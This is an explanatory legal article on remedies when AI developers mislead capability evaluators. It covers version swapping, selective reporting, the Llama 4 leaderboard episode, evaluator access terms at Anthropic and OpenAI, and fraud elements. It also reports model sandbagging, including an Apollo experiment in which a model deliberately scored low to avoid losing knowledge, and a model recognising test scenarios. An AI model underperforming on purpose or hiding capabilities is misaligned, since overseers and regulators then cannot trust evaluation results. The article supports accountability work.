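# Legal remedies when an AI developer misleads evaluators about model capabilities

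## How a developer can mislead the people who test its models

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and outsiders rely on the results. A regulator may read them in a filing. A government institute may run its own tests on a copy that the company supplies, while a customer or shareholder may see only a score in a press release. In all these cases, the developer knows more about the model than the person judging it and largely controls what that person sees. A developer that abuses that control may face fines, court orders, damages and, in serious cases, prosecution. The available remedies depend on what the developer misstated and to whom.

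An evaluator is anyone outside the developer who tests a model or relies on test results to judge its risk, including an official who only reads the report. Most of the law in the following sections concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Each statute defines these companies differently, by computing power or by revenue.

### What a low score shows

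A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The testers first work out how the model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that use the same skills, and try to get the model to complete them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes an agreed precaution, such as holding back the release or pausing training until it has dealt with the risk.

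Success on a proxy task shows that the model can do it, but failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort made during a test to bring out the model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives carefully written prompts and access to external tools as examples. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it must answer in one attempt may pass once it can run code, read the error message and try again.

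METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that on certain multi-step tasks, how testers elicited a model's abilities changed the measured results much more than which model version they tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which cites that result, concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about only one testing configuration.

A low score therefore supports a claim of safety only if, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, the testers considered all the relevant threats, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real thing, and elicitation was adequate. How much elicitation is adequate depends on the threat. If the worry is human misuse, the testers need to get more out of the model than a criminal could. That may be achievable if they can retrain the model and use a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access.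 If the worry is a model acting on its own, there is no human adversary to outdo, so the testers would have to come close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart think it unclear how anyone could currently justify saying that they had. They want regulation to make developers publish and defend these assumptions. Such a rule would also matter legally, because the published assumptions would be statements that someone could later prove false.

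Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

### Forms of distortion

The simplest way for a developer to mislead evaluators without falsifying data is to have them test one version of a model and then release another. Developers keep many versions at once, including intermediate checkpoints, research models, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The audit's findings may be true of the system it covered, but they mislead when someone presents them as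 findings about the others.

Limits on access and time work differently, because they change what testers can find. A team with a chat window and a few days will find less than one with months and a view of the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Developers could also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the deeper assessments. A developer may have honest reasons to restrict access, such as preventing theft of the model, but the restriction becomes misleading when the developer passes off a brief, shallow test as a thorough one.

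A developer can also mislead evaluators by choosing which results to report. Every test score depends partly on luck, so a developer that runs many tests and publishes one can choose the score that luck has moved in its favor. It will prefer the highest score if it wants to impress customers and the lowest if it wants to look harmless. More directly, it can withhold a specific bad result. Published documents seldom contain enough detail for outsiders to tell whether a company softened or omitted a negative finding.

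A developer can also publish an accurate score but misdescribe the test that produced it. It might overstate the number of attempts the model had, or claim that testers had tools or unrestricted versions of the model that they never received. Because scores depend heavily on how testers elicit a model's capabilities, a false account of the test conditions can make an accurate score misleading.

Finally, a statement can be accurate when the developer makes it and wrong a month later. A new tool, a looser filter or more computing time per answer can change what a system can do, even if the underlying model stays the same. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to file a Model Report with the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. They must update the report if a material change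 in capabilities undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If they deliberately change a model already on the market in a way that triggers an update, they must finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market. For their most capable models, they must also file an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A gap between a test result and a model's later behaviour does not by itself prove that the developer misled evaluators. Evaluation is still unreliable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some failures of AI agents may appear only in real use, where pre-release tests cannot catch them. Someone who finds such a gap has reason to ask for the test records but does not yet have a legal case.

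### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 is a well-documented case in which the tested model differed from the released one. The test measured how much people liked the model's answers, which has little to do with danger, and the difference made the released model look better than it was. A developer hiding a dangerous ability would want its model to look less capable, but it could likewise have evaluators test a different model from the one it releases.

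Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a model's rating rises as it wins. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the company's mid-sized model, Maverick, with a rating of 1417 earned by "an experimental chat version", which put it in second place. The Maverick that people could download was a different version. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

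LMArena objected within days. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said it had released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review and arranged to rank the downloadable version. That version came 32nd, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

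Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users noticed to implementations that still needed stabilising. The Verge noted that Meta had not broken any explicit rule of the leaderboard.

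Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with the language-model project after the first Llama, so his account is weaker evidence than a team member's would be. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased model versions to raise its scores.

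Meta also selected which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena before the release. The leaderboard let some developers do this without requiring them to publish every score. If 27 variants were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality too, so the real bias could be larger or smaller. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard.

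Llama 4 is a difficult case for a lawyer because Meta mentioned the experimental version in the same sentence as the score, so a careful reader could have noticed. Willison, who follows these models closely, did not. He told The Verge that the second place had been impressive, but that the score was "completely worthless to me" without the model that earned it. The difference is material if it would have mattered to the recipient's decision, and a ranking of 32nd instead of second suggests that it would have mattered to anyone choosing a model by rank.

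### Developer sandbagging and model sandbagging

In developer sandbagging, a developer deliberately arranges a test so that the model appears less capable than it is. The developer can use any of the distortions described above to do this. In model sandbagging, the model itself underperforms without the developer intending it.

An experiment by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, shows what model sandbagging looks like. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it in a guide for clients. The researchers gave models the goal of advancing mathematical research, then set them a multiplication test. The files included a note that the developers would remove the model's mathematical knowledge if it scored above 50%. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 answered 34% of the questions correctly. With a note that it would lose this knowledge for scoring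 *below* 50%, it answered 99% correctly. Nobody had instructed the model to fail, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the note. The experiment therefore shows that a model can behave this way but does not measure how often one would in an ordinary test.

A developer may itself be misled about what its model can do. *Position* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators and users depend heavily on what developers disclose, so a developer's mistaken belief about its model spreads to everyone who relies on those disclosures. People can then make false statements about the model while being honest. This matters in law because fraud claims require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise "deception", whatever they knew or intended, and its glossary counts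 a model's detecting an evaluation and under-performing as a form of deception.

The two kinds of sandbagging can overlap once a developer has been warned. Before Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, Apollo Research found that the model recognised test scenarios as tests more often than any other model it had observed. Meta investigated and found early evidence that this awareness might affect behaviour on a small subset of its alignment evaluations, which examine how a model behaves more than what it can do. It judged the matter "not a blocking concern for release" and, as Kahn reports, disclosed all this in a blog post, which let readers discount the results as they saw fit. If a developer received a similar warning about its capability tests, kept it quiet and presented the low scores as reliable, it would be making a misleading statement even though the underperformance came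 from the model.

Outside testers will often be unable to tell whether a developer misled them by mistake or on purpose. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lower two can catch errors but are less likely to catch intentional deception. The upper two aim to catch deception but were not yet feasible in January 2026. Proof of intent is therefore more likely to come from a company's internal messages, test logs and employees than from the model.

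### Four audiences

A developer's false statement to a regulator can break one law, and the same statement to customers can break a different law or none. Four audiences therefore need separate treatment, although a single document may reach all of them.

A regulator has legal authority over the developer. The main example in Europe is the AI Office. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, California and New York have passed statutes for frontier developers. A regulator usually seeks a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state for breaking the law, without a criminal conviction.

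Government testing institutes have expertise but much less power. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Developers take part voluntarily, so their obligations to an institute come mostly from their agreement with it and from general laws against deceiving the government.

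A contracted evaluator is a private organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests a model by arrangement with its developer. The contract sets the terms of access and often what the evaluator may publish. If the developer misleads the evaluator, the natural claims are breach of contract and fraud. The EU code also requires signatories to bring in qualified external evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or a reasonable search finds no qualified evaluator. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this as including access to the model's internal activations and to the versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

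The public and investors usually see only what the developer publishes, such as benchmark scores, safety reports and statements to shareholders. Consumer-protection law and securities law cover much of this material. An individual reader can sue under a particular statute only if it carries a private right of action, which allows people other than the government to sue for its breach. Otherwise, only public authorities can enforce that statute, though the reader may still have a claim under general law, such as fraud. In the United States, even a good claim under state law can fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including claims for damages.

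## What has to be proved

The facts a person must prove to win a legal claim are called its elements. Claims about deception mostly draw on the same six elements: a statement or a duty to make one, falsity, materiality, a guilty state of mind, reliance by the recipient, and harm. A private plaintiff suing for fraud must prove nearly all of them. A regulator seeking a penalty often doesn't have to prove reliance or harm, and sometimes doesn't have to prove a guilty state of mind.

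An invented example shows how each element applies to a test result. A developer wants to know how much its model helps novices plan the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Testers call this help "uplift", meaning the improvement over what people could do without the model. In the developer's standard trial, people using the public version complete 22% of the steps, and people with only a search engine complete 20%. In a later, unrestricted trial, people using a version with extra tools and no safety training complete 45%. The developer then publishes a safety report stating that "the model showed no meaningful uplift" and omitting the unrestricted trial.

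### A statement or a duty to speak

A developer that publishes nothing is hard to sue for fraud, even if it had a duty to disclose. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main federal rule against securities fraud. Macquarie's subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations body capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were contracting for less storage, its shares fell 41%. An investor argued that federal disclosure rules required Macquarie to disclose the cap. The Court held unanimously that breaking such a duty does not support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission makes a statement the company made misleading.

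A developer can breach a disclosure statute without saying anything false, by failing to publish what the statute requires. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

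### False statements and half-truths

The sentence in the example can be read as a claim about the model or only about the standard trial. The unrestricted trial contradicts the first reading. The second is arguably true, since the difference in the standard trial was two percentage points. The developer's lawyers will prefer the second reading, but a true statement can still be a half-truth if it leaves out the unrestricted trial.

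In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court defined half-truths as statements that are true as far as they go but omit critical qualifying information. The Court gave the example of a seller who tells a buyer about two planned roads near a property but not about a third that might cut through it. The case concerned a Massachusetts clinic that billed a public health programme using codes for particular kinds of therapy. According to the complaint, only one of the five professionals who treated a teenage patient was properly licensed. The codes implied that qualified staff had provided the therapy, so the bills could be misleading even if every session took place.

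The developer's report has a similar defect. A reader who learns of one reassuring trial will assume that the developer has no tougher one with the opposite result. In *Escobar*, the Court also rejected the argument that a statement is a half-truth only if it discloses some of the bad news, because a statement containing only favourable facts can mislead just as much. Half-truths are a less certain basis for prosecution, since *Thompson v. United States* (2025) held that one federal false-statement crime does not cover statements that are misleading but true.

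### Facts and opinions

The developer might instead have written "we believe the model provides no meaningful uplift". The words "we believe" give it some protection. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), pension funds sued a pharmacy company under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement that a company files before selling securities to the public. The company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, but the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

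An opinion is false, however, if the speaker does not hold it. It may also include a false statement of fact. A chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" has also asserted that the company uses one. An opinion can also mislead through what it implies about its basis. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will expect that the company consulted lawyers and is not contradicting their advice. By the same reasoning, readers of the developer's opinion would expect that the developer tested the model seriously and has no strong contrary result.

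The developer need not disclose every doubt. The Court wrote that a company's opinion is not misleading merely because it leaves out one junior attorney's objection to a practice that six senior colleagues approve. A single researcher's doubts might likewise matter little. The unrestricted trial is harder to dismiss because it measured what a capable person misusing the model might obtain.

In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court interpreted Section 11, but it found the same principles in the general law of misrepresentation. They apply most strongly when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, as a developer does about its own model. Hedges and disclaimers still matter, because the Court expects readers to consider a statement in context.

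### Materiality

In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court drew on the general law of misrepresentation, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knows or has reason to know that the particular recipient does. Almost nobody would care about a difference between 20% and 22%, but the 45% result could matter a great deal, especially if the developer's safety framework promised to delay release at that level.

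A rule that makes something compulsory does not automatically make it material. *Escobar* applied the False Claims Act, which penalises people who defraud the federal government of money. The Court called the materiality standard "demanding" and rejected the government's argument that, if a health contract required American-made staplers, a contractor who used foreign ones without mentioning it would violate the Act. It added that paying a claim in full despite knowing of a violation is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that learns of the unrestricted trial and keeps paying for the model on the same terms would therefore weaken its own case.

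### State of mind

Any of three states of mind usually satisfies the scienter requirement. The Supreme Court defined them for the False Claims Act in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), following the general law of fraud. Actual knowledge means knowing that the statement is false. Deliberate ignorance means knowing of a substantial risk that it is false and intentionally avoiding finding out. Reckless disregard means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false and making the statement anyway. A developer that carelessly overlooks a spreadsheet has none of the three.

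Securities plaintiffs also face an early obstacle, which *Speech Without Speakers* (Ligansky, 2024) describes. Under a 1995 statute, their complaint must set out facts that raise a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. The judge compares that inference with innocent explanations, and a tie favours the plaintiff. The requirement is hard to meet in a dispute about unpublished tests, because the company usually holds the logs and memos that would support the inference.

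### Reliance and harm

Reliance means the recipient acted on the statement. A contracted evaluator could show reliance by proving that it cancelled a planned pathogen test after reading the developer's report. Harm may be harder to prove. If nobody has misused the model, the public has faced a danger without suffering a loss that a court can compensate. The evaluator might claim the cost of repeating its work. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove that they lost money and that the misrepresentation caused the loss, for example by showing that the share price fell when the unrestricted trial became public.

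The main claims against a developer combine the elements differently. The table lists what a claimant must prove to establish a breach. Obtaining a particular remedy may require further proof.

| Claim | What the developer did | Materiality | State of mind | Reliance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud | Made a false statement or half-truth, or stayed silent despite a special duty to disclose | Yes | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | Yes | Yes |
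| Private suit under Rule 10b-5 | Made a false statement or half-truth in connection with the purchase or sale of a security | Yes | Intent to deceive or recklessness | Yes | Economic loss caused by the misstatement |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Made a false statement or half-truth in a registration statement, or left out a required fact | Yes | None for the issuing company | Usually no | Loss on the security, unless the company proves another cause |
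| False Claims Act | Made a false or misleading claim for federal money | Yes | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | No | Not for civil penalties |
| Deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act | Made a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Yes | None | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failed to publish a required report | Yes, for statements | None, but the law exempts reasonable good-faith statements | No | No |
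| EU AI Act fine over an information request | Gave the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Not a separate element | Intent or negligence | No | No |
| Federal crime of false statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001) | Lied in a federal matter, or concealed a fact it had a duty to disclose | Yes | Knowing and wilful | No | No |

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company knows things only through people, so a claimant who has to prove scienter must find someone whose state of mind the law attributes to the company. How hard that is depends on who knew about the stronger result.

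Suppose first that the chief executive read a memo about the unrestricted trial and then approved the report. This is the easiest case to prove. Courts attribute an agent's deceptive intent to the company when that agent is responsible for the misstatement, and Ligansky lists access to contradictory internal memoranda among the facts that support an inference of scienter. Rewording the sentence as an opinion would do little to protect the developer, because the chief executive knew of evidence that undercut it. The best remaining defence is that the chief executive honestly thought the unrestricted trial was unimportant.

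If the testing staff knew a statement was false and the executives did not, the result may depend on which court hears the case. In securities suits, the federal appeals courts for the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits require investors to identify a particular person behind the statement who knew it was false. The Sixth Circuit took a somewhat broader view in a separate suit against Omnicare, where it considered whether the company knew what its internal audit and compliance staff knew (Orrick, *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees' Knowledge to Corporation*). The court required a reasonably close connection between that knowledge and the misstatement, according to Burr & Forman's *Sixth Circuit Narrows Collective-Knowledge For PSLRA Scienter*. It later held that an executive's intent does not count as the company's unless that executive made a public misstatement (A&O Shearman, *Sixth Circuit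 Holds That An Employee's State Of Mind Cannot Be Imputed*, 2016). A head of testing who supplied the false sentence for the safety report would be much more closely connected to the misstatement than a researcher who never saw it.

The Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits sometimes allow a suit to proceed without a named culprit. If a statement about a company's core operations is dramatically false, these courts may infer that the officials who issued it knew it was false. Ligansky imagines a drug maker that announces a safe new cancer treatment after scientists at a foreign subsidiary have found a terrible side effect. Investors would lose even under this approach, because the drug is not yet a core product. Ligansky argues that courts should extend the inference to any subject that substantially affects a company's finances. Frontier developers would find it harder to argue that a statement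 did not concern a core product, since their main models usually are core products. But if the dispute is over whether 45% is "meaningful", the statement may not count as dramatically false.

Claimants also cannot always combine what different employees knew. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a False Claims Act case over a Nuclear Regulatory Commission contract with strict conflict-of-interest terms, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove scienter by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected*, 2010). If an engineer knew the 45% figure but never saw the report, and the report's writer never saw the figure, neither knew the report was misleading. A claimant would get far more useful testimony from an engineer who saw both the figure and the report.

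A developer that suspected a problem and chose not to look is in a weaker position than one that knew nothing. If a tester warns the safety chief that the standard trial is too easy, and the chief cancels the unrestricted trial to keep a bad result out of the files, that is deliberate ignorance, which the False Claims Act expressly covers. The claimant still has to prove the suspicion and the reason for cancelling, because a shortage of money or time would suggest an innocent explanation. If the company offered its conclusion as an opinion, the claimant can also argue under *Omnicare* that readers would have expected an inquiry the company never made. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the National Law Review predicted that False Claims Act cases would depend increasingly on companies' systems and structures. For a developer, the question could be why test warnings never reached the people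 who approved its reports.

In the last version, the unrestricted trial also produces 22%, because the model deliberately underperforms. Nobody at the company suspects this, and outsiders discover the model's real ability after release. Fraud claims fail for lack of scienter. The law can attribute people's knowledge and intent to a company, but not a model's, because a model is not a person. The statement "the model showed no meaningful uplift in our trials" would also be literally true, although "the model cannot provide meaningful uplift" would be false. Claims that require no guilty state of mind could still cover the broader statement, subject to defences such as SB 53's.

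Researchers have found that model sandbagging can escape detection, so a claimant cannot rely on the released model's performance alone. The claimant needs evidence from before the developer published the result, such as a test run in which the model performed better, a warning, or an instruction to weaken the test. Timing matters because the Supreme Court in *Supervalu* looked to what the defendants thought when they submitted their claims, not afterwards. A developer that repeats the old result after discovering the sandbagging makes a new statement with a different state of mind.

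### The unsettled-science defence

A developer will often raise the serious defence that evaluation science is unsettled and that its statement was an honest judgement. In the example, it could argue that few criminals would obtain an unrestricted version of the model, so the standard trial better represented the risk. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about the assumptions behind evaluations also leave room for honest disagreement. Ligansky includes disagreement about scientific data among the innocent explanations that courts weigh against scienter.

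A developer that believes the science is that uncertain also has little basis for claiming, without qualification, that its model provides no uplift. It could have reported both trials and explained why it gave more weight to one.

An ambiguous term does not excuse a speaker who believed the statement was false. In *Supervalu*, pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. They reported their higher retail prices, although they had offered customers discounts for years. An appeals court ruled for them because someone could reasonably have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning because the pharmacies' own beliefs mattered, and there was evidence that they thought the discounted prices were the right ones to report. "Meaningful uplift" is ambiguous too. If the developer's internal memo called the 45% result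 meaningful, the company could not defend itself by finding a stricter definition later. *Supervalu* interpreted the False Claims Act, but the Court relied on the general law of fraud, so the argument is useful in other fraud cases.

A claim tied to a defined method is easier to check. If the developer had written that 60 people used an unrestricted version of the model and that uplift was below five percentage points, a court could check the number of participants, the model version and the score against the test logs without deciding how best to measure danger. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that courts treated an industry-defined term as a testable claim in the GM and Cruise driverless-car litigation.

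This gives developers a legal reason to be vague. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, advise companies that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because a claimant is less likely to be able to measure it against a definition. Courts often dismiss general assurances about safety as puffery, which is promotional talk too vague to count as a factual claim. Mandatory reports only partly counter this incentive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for its disclosures, so a developer may be able to comply in terms too general for anyone to prove false.

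## What evaluators and employees can do first

An evaluator that suspects a developer misled it rarely has the internal messages and logs that would prove the case. It has its own records of the test and often a right to publish. An employee may have seen the proof but could lose their job for sharing it. Their safe options depend largely on the agreements they signed before the dispute and on who receives the information.

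### When an evaluator suspects a problem

Suppose the developer in the uplift example asked an outside evaluator to review its safety report but showed the evaluator only the standard trial, in which the model barely helped. After the release, the evaluator hears about the unrestricted trial and its 45% result. The evaluator should first record the model's version, the dates of access, the tools and safety filters in place, the documents it received, and any requests the developer refused. It should also save its prompts and the model's answers, as far as the contract permits, because access often ends with the project.

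The record is stronger if it includes a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file will almost certainly produce a different string. An evaluator that reaches the model over the internet cannot check that the hash belongs to the model answering its questions. But if the developer has supplied the hash in writing, a court or regulator with access to the company's files can compare it with the hash of the released version. The evaluator can also ask the tested and released versions the same questions many times. Different answers would justify further investigation but would not prove a switch, since a new filter could also explain them.

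Next, the evaluator should ask the developer to confirm the important facts in writing. "Did you test a version without safety training, and what was its highest score?" is a better question than "Was your testing thorough?" because someone can later check the answer against the logs. METR used an "assurance checklist" in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The published version left out the checklist's wording and some other material, but Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Written questions can also help prove scienter if the developer repeats a claim after the evaluator has pointed to contrary evidence.

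If the answers are unsatisfactory, the evaluator should qualify or withdraw its finding. The US auditing standard AS 2905 already sets out a procedure for this in financial auditing. An auditor who discovers that a past report rested on wrong facts should ask the client to tell the people relying on it. If the client refuses, the auditor should notify the client's board, the relevant regulators and, where practicable, the people it knows are relying on the report. AI evaluators can write a similar procedure into their contracts. They can also follow METR (2026), which updated its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, kept both versions public and explained the differences. An evaluator that leaves an unsound finding in place risks claims from people who relied on it, as happened to the certifier in the PIP breast-implant case.

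A public correction should state only what the evaluator knows. A statement such as "We tested version A, and the developer has not confirmed that it released version A" is easy to defend. Accusing the developer of deliberate deception invites a defamation suit, and the evaluator will rarely have evidence of intent.

The evaluator can also take its records to an authority, such as California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection covers people who work for outside evaluators. It does not cover reports to foreign authorities, however, and does not expressly excuse a breach of a confidentiality agreement. The testing contract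 should therefore permit reports to authorities, including foreign ones.

### Who can redact, delay or veto a report

Until recently, a developer could stop an outside review. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of their review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

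Anthropic gave up the veto in the arrangement it described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

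Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information in that report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that much of the evidence was missing, but they could not check METR's reasoning.

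Access to Anthropic's private documents also let METR compare them with what the company had told the public. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording matched the private estimate, so this is weak evidence of deception, but it left out uncertainty that readers might have wanted to know about. In its review of the report's section on automated research (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed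 an early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

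Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can therefore hold back an employee's warning that Apollo cannot confirm, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest to it. If OpenAI does sign an attestation, Apollo gains a formal company statement that someone could later prove false.

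The other two pilots have different aims. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| Arrangement | What the developer can redact | Veto or delay | What the evaluator can disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
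| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, on earlier terms | Any part | Veto | Whether Anthropic used its rights |
| METR at Anthropic, as announced in October 2026 | Narrow categories set in advance | No veto | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request a delay | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |
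| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay; no results on internal-only models | Refused access, and restrictions that affected its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits make evidence of intent harder to find. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite answer on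 whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

The terms for government testers are harder to compare. In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, but did not say in the announcement who could redact, delay or veto findings. The British government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with the same two companies are not legally binding. Unless it had a separate binding agreement, the British institute would therefore have to rely on publicity, an end to cooperation or some other law if a developer misled it.

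An institute should record the model version beside every score, because accounts of what evaluators received can be imprecise. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but its answer does not show which version produced which result.

### Why contract damages are small

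A developer that breaks a testing agreement can be liable for breach of contract even if it acted by mistake. The evaluator must prove a binding agreement, a broken promise and a resulting loss, but not scienter. If the developer promised to disclose every relevant trial, leaving out the unrestricted one is a breach whatever the reason. If it promised only "reasonable cooperation", a breach is much harder to prove.

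A contract claim may not recover much, because damages compensate the evaluator for its own loss, not for the danger to the public. Suppose four people spent six weeks on the review at $5,000 per person per week, or $120,000 in total. If they have to repeat all of it, the evaluator might recover about $120,000. It generally could not claim the full cost of both reviews, because it would have paid for one even if the developer had kept its promise. Damage to its reputation could be larger but is hard to prove with the certainty courts require.

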